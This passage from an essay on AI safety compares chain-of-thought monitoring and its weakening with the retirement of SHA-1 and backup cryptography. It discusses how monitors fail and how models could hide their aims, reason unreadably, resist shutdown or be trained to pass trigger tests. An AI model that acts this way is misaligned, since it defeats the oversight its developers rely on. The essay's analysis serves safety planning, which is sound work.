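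Tests will probably be somewhere in between. If they catch half of the flawed methods and never reject a sound one, a method that passes has about a 5.3% chance of being flawed. A field with only one method could run the same tests, but if that method failed, developers would have to stop or accept the danger, whereas with five methods they could try another.

Companies could also use the same varied set of protections. If all five companies relied on the same two independent layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both layers failed would be 1%. If each company instead built its own independent pair, the chance that at least one pair failed would be about 4.9%. So where one failure is enough for disaster, it is better to protect each system with several different methods than to have each company rely on a different one. However, if the shared pair failed, it would fail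 everywhere at once, and the 1% holds only if the layers are independent.

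## Whether the field could switch later

When several companies rely on the same protection, it can fail for all of them at once, and the harm depends partly on how quickly they can replace it. If replacing it is quick and easy, early convergence does little damage, because the field can use the method that looks best now and change later.

To switch, somebody has to notice that the current method is failing, AI companies have to decide to replace it, researchers have to get a replacement working, and the companies have to release models that use it. Suppose the current method will become dangerous in 24 months. If the companies notice today and need three months to decide, 12 to develop a replacement and six to release it, they finish in 21 months. If they take six months to notice, they finish in 27 months, which is three months too late.

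### Why switching could be easy

Leading laboratories release new models every few months, so they often have a chance to change their training methods. They run most of their models on their own servers, so they can replace a model for every customer within days. Only a handful of companies have to decide whether to switch, and each can act without waiting for the others.

The spread of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, shows how fast training can change. Pachocki says that results in mid-2023 gave OpenAI confidence in this kind of training. The company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released their own. But this change made models much more capable and left the existing pretraining in place. A safety method that made models weaker, or replaced pretraining,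 would probably spread more slowly.

A visible failure could create demand for a better method. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes scenarios in which AI gradually disempowers people without meaningful opposition, and argues that social reactions can redirect a technology. Such reactions can be fast. Within days of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors offline, and they never restarted. But Germans wanted fewer reactors rather than a better design. An AI accident could likewise lead to a pause, or to more layers of the familiar method, without increasing support for any rival method.

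### Why switching could be hard

Rules and audits can make a familiar method easier to keep than to replace. If a regulator takes one month to renew a familiar safety case but six to assess a new kind, a company that switches waits five months longer for approval than competitors that don't. Its staff also have to learn the new method and rebuild their tools, and a careful company would run both methods side by side until it trusted the new one.

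Customers can also resist a switch. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because people complained. Businesses that have built software around a model's behavior have more practical reasons to object. A company also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so switching wouldn't change those copies.

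A replacement may not be ready when the main method fails. Dung and Mai think Scientist AI could conceivably fit into today's training sequence, but say that finding out would take substantial experimental work. If that work starts only after the main method has failed, the replacement could take years to develop. AI agents might speed this up, but they would have been built with the failing method, so a company that no longer trusted its models would have to decide whether to let them write the code for their replacement.

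The biggest difficulty is probably noticing the failure. A model that had learned to hide its aims might give no visible sign of trouble, unlike the pests in Peru's cotton fields. The companies would then see no reason to switch, even if switching were easy.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

A laboratory that uses chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, can come to depend on one property of its models. An automated monitor reads a model's chain of thought and flags signs that the model intends to misbehave. This works only while models write their important reasoning in language the monitor can understand.

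Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They gave two reasons why monitoring can work. First, models need written reasoning for hard tasks. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, although this is less dependable.

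Korbak and colleagues listed several ways to lose this property:

- Developers could do much more training that rewards only correct results, and the reasoning could drift away from readable English.
- They could train the reasoning itself to be shorter or look better, so that it no longer reflected how the model reached its decision.
- Training on final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, because the same network produces both.
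- New designs could let models reason at length in their internal activity, without writing anything.

The group wanted developers to measure how well monitoring worked, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. If monitoring became less effective during training, a developer could return to an earlier saved version. They recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety research. They also warned that firmly committing to keep reasoning in its current form might rule out something better, since training the reasoning directly could plausibly make models much better aligned.

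OpenAI came to rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. Pachocki calls it the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train that reasoning to look acceptable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, though monitors can also use a model's actions and internal activity.

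Safety cases written around one method can deepen the dependence on it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) notes that for such safety cases to work, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs with monitorable chains-of-thought", perhaps with a second model to translate their reasoning. A developer with a safer system of another kind would need a new safety case. The European code of practice leaves companies freer to change methods. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the code the evaluation of monitorability becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office. A company could submit that filing regardless of the method it used.

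Monitoring has become harder since 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was reassuring, but by November the company expected monitoring to get harder as models became more intelligent. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. This can happen without anyone choosing it. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional.

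Some of the loss may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their final output. In one experiment, they first trained a model to reason briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and readable. Training with the new reward then recovered 56% of the average loss on a set of science questions, but only 42% on a broader test and 24% on mathematics problems. It preserved roughly three-quarters or more of the reduction in length. These results are encouraging, although the researchers had deliberately caused the damage they repaired.

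OpenAI noticed the decline before it led to any known catastrophe. That is a good sign for the first stage of a switch, but work on a replacement is further behind. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, but the forum post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says there is currently "no promising backup plan". Anthropic's monitors of internal activity aren't ready to take over either.

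### The slow retirement of SHA-1

Cryptographers have more experience replacing a shared protection. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, and people often sign that string instead of the whole file. An attacker who can make two contracts with the same hash, called a collision, can get someone to sign the harmless one and then attach the signature to the other.

The hash function SHA-1 produces 160-bit outputs, so finding a collision by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly 2,000 times fewer. The attack was still impractical, but it showed that SHA-1 was weaker than people had thought. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published a replacement family, SHA-2, in 2002.

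| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | SHA-1 becomes a US federal standard |
| 2005 | Researchers describe the first serious attack |
| 2006 | NIST tells federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use SHA-2 for them after 2010 |
| 2012 and 2015 | NIST again tells agencies to stop |
| 2017 | Researchers in Amsterdam and at Google produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash |
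| 2022 | NIST sets a final end date |
| 2030 | SHA-1 is due to leave its last approved uses |

The full retirement will thus take 25 years from the first serious attack, even though a replacement already existed at that time. Part of the delay was reasonable, because collisions don't threaten every use of a hash function and NIST dealt with signatures first. But many products also had to change. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) counted 2,272 cryptographic modules in NIST's validation program.

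The web moved faster because a few companies controlled access to it. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public websites, so site owners had to replace them or lose visitors. The position of the leading AI laboratories is closer to this case than to the federal retirement.

### Backups with different mathematics

SHA-2 builds its hashes in much the same way as SHA-1, so the 2005 attack made people worry about both. In 2007 NIST opened a public competition for a new function. It received 64 entries and in 2012 chose Keccak, which became SHA-3. SHA-1 and SHA-2 mix each block of a file into a running value and derive the hash from the final value. Keccak mixes the blocks into a much larger internal state and uses only part of it as the hash. An attack on the older design would therefore probably not work on the newer one.

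Nobody has found the feared attack on SHA-2. NIST approved SHA-3 for the same uses but told agencies they didn't need to switch. The competition took years of expert work and produced a function that most people don't need. But nobody could have known that in 2007, and if SHA-2 had failed, starting the search afterwards would have been much worse.

NIST began another competition in 2016, for encryption and signatures that could withstand quantum computers. In July 2022 it chose a main method for exchanging secret keys, now called ML-KEM, and kept four others under study as alternatives. One of them was SIKE, which used maps between elliptic curves and had attractively small keys. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. The attack used a theorem from 1997,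 but researchers had studied the idea behind SIKE since 2011 without seeing that the theorem could break it.

The failure did little harm because SIKE was still only a candidate. If NIST had kept it as the only backup because it was so different from ML-KEM, NIST would have had no backup left. A reserve method needs its own critics, and having more than one reserve is safer.

In March 2025 NIST chose HQC as the backup to ML-KEM. ML-KEM relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while HQC relies on the error-correcting codes used to repair garbled messages. Dustin Moody, who leads the project, said in CyberInsider's *NIST selects HQC as a backup post quantum encryption algorithm* that the agency wanted a fallback in case ML-KEM proved vulnerable. HQC needs more computing power than ML-KEM. SecurityWeek describes the backup for signatures as larger and slower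 than the main choices but useful because it relies on hash functions.

The backup for key exchange still isn't finished. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out which existing standards organizations need to leave and which they should adopt. *What NIST’s Post-Quantum Cryptography Plan Means For Companies And Their Suppliers* (Swayne, 2026) notes that the move requires coordinated changes across a whole company. In December, federal agencies urged organizations to hurry because AI discoveries had affected some existing cryptography, according to *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The two main new standards both depend on lattices, so organizations are moving to one family of mathematics without a finished alternative for key exchange. That is probably still better than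 staying with methods that a quantum computer could break, but it shows how urgency can force a field to converge before it has a backup.

### What carries over to AI safety

Cryptographers get much clearer evidence of failure than AI developers do. Anyone can check in seconds that two different files have the same SHA-1 hash, and after that nobody can reasonably argue that the function resists collisions. If a monitor misses a model's bad intentions, there may be no evidence to publish. Even if somebody catches one case, the developer can call it a rare mistake, fix it and carry on. An AI company could therefore get a warning equivalent to the 2005 attack on SHA-1 and not recognize it.

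Clear tests don't guarantee advance warning, though. SHA-1 had publicly known weaknesses for 12 years before anyone produced a collision, while SIKE went from promising to useless almost overnight. A spy agency that broke a code would keep it secret, so even cryptographers learn only of the failures someone chooses to reveal.

Hash functions are also easier to replace than safety methods. SHA-2 and SHA-3 do the same job, so a programmer can often switch between them by changing a few lines of code. NIST encourages designing systems to make such changes easy, a practice known as *crypto agility*. A laboratory can do the same for protections that are separate from the model. It can replace an output filter without retraining, but to replace RLHF with iterated amplification it would need to train a new model in a different way.

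Once a replacement works, switching is probably easier for AI laboratories than it is in cryptography, because the laboratories control their own servers. But noticing the failure and developing the replacement are harder. The most useful lesson from SHA-3 and HQC is to start work on an alternative while the main method still appears sound.

Cryptographers also reduce the risk of the changeover by using two methods together. Many web connections now combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. An AI company could similarly keep its old monitors while it tests new ones. But keeping old options is also risky. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force some web connections to use deliberately weak encryption left over from American export rules of the 1990s. Similarly, if an AI company can switch between safeguards, somebody in a hurry can switch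 to the weakest one.

### Reserves, review dates and triggers

A *funded reserve* is a team that keeps an alternative method ready to use. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if today's training turns out to produce models that resist shutdown, laboratories could switch to a design proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent with this design has preferences only between outcomes where it runs for the same length of time, so it should have no reason to give anything up to delay its shutdown.

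The reserve's team should regularly show that the method works on a recent model, and outsiders should try to break it, because a paper and some old code alone would not make the reserve useful. In the example at the start of this section, a reserve that cut development from 12 months to six would make up for the six months the companies took to notice the problem.

Suppose a reserve team of 20 costs $50 million a year, including AI agents and training runs. If there is a 5% chance each year that the field needs the team's method, and having it ready saves 12 months, the team breaks even when each month saved is worth about $83 million. That seems little to pay to avoid a month in which several leading companies must either stop or use unsafe models. But most of the benefit would go to others, so no single company has enough reason to fund the team.

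Backup safety methods also become less useful over time, because models change, good researchers leave for projects that people use, and funders lose patience with a team whose work nobody has needed. Small experiments may miss flaws that appear when a billion people use a method. And a company that believes it has a backup may take more risks with its main method.

*Review dates* require a company to justify its method again at a fixed time. NIST similarly requires cryptographic modules for federal use to be validated again every five years, and after 2030 it won't let the government buy modules that still use SHA-1. For AI, five years would cover many generations of models, so a review every six months or with each major model makes more sense. The company would have to name the properties its method depends on, such as readable reasoning, show that they still hold, and compare the method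 with the best available alternative.

Frequent reviews take time that safety staff would otherwise spend improving the method. Deadlines can also cause queues, which is why NIST advised companies to submit their new modules early. A more serious weakness is that reviewers may keep extending the date. NIST told agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures, and told them again in 2015. If approval lapsed automatically, the deadline would be harder to ignore, but the authorities would be under great pressure to grant an exception if no replacement existed.

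*Triggers* commit a company to act when a measurement passes an agreed level. For example, a company might promise to stop using a model for sensitive work and return to an earlier version if its monitors caught less than a set share of planted misbehavior. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of OpenAI's tests and the code for its main measure in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Several companies could use these as a common starting point. Companies can agree on a level more easily before anyone knows whose product it would affect.

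A trigger has to balance false alarms against delay. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time and a company runs it every three months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 19%. Requiring two bad results in a row cuts this to about 0.7% if the errors are independent, but it delays the response by three months. Also, if each test catches a real decline 90% of the time, the first two tests will both catch it only 81% of the time.

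Nobody yet knows where to set the trigger's level. Korbak and colleagues treated it as an open question how monitorable a model must be before a developer can rely on monitoring. Companies could also train their models to score well on the trigger's test. Anwar and colleagues' method could restore real information to a model's reasoning, but training on the test itself might improve little besides the score. A company that sets its own trigger can also change it when a competitor moves ahead, so an outside body would need the power to enforce the trigger.

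Even a well-designed trigger responds only to failures somebody has thought to measure. It also needs a response the company can carry out. The most practical response for now is to return to an earlier model, since every laboratory has older models and knows much more about how they behave in use. The company would lose some capability, and attackers with newer models might find the old one easier to defeat, but the company wouldn't have to wait for a new safety method.
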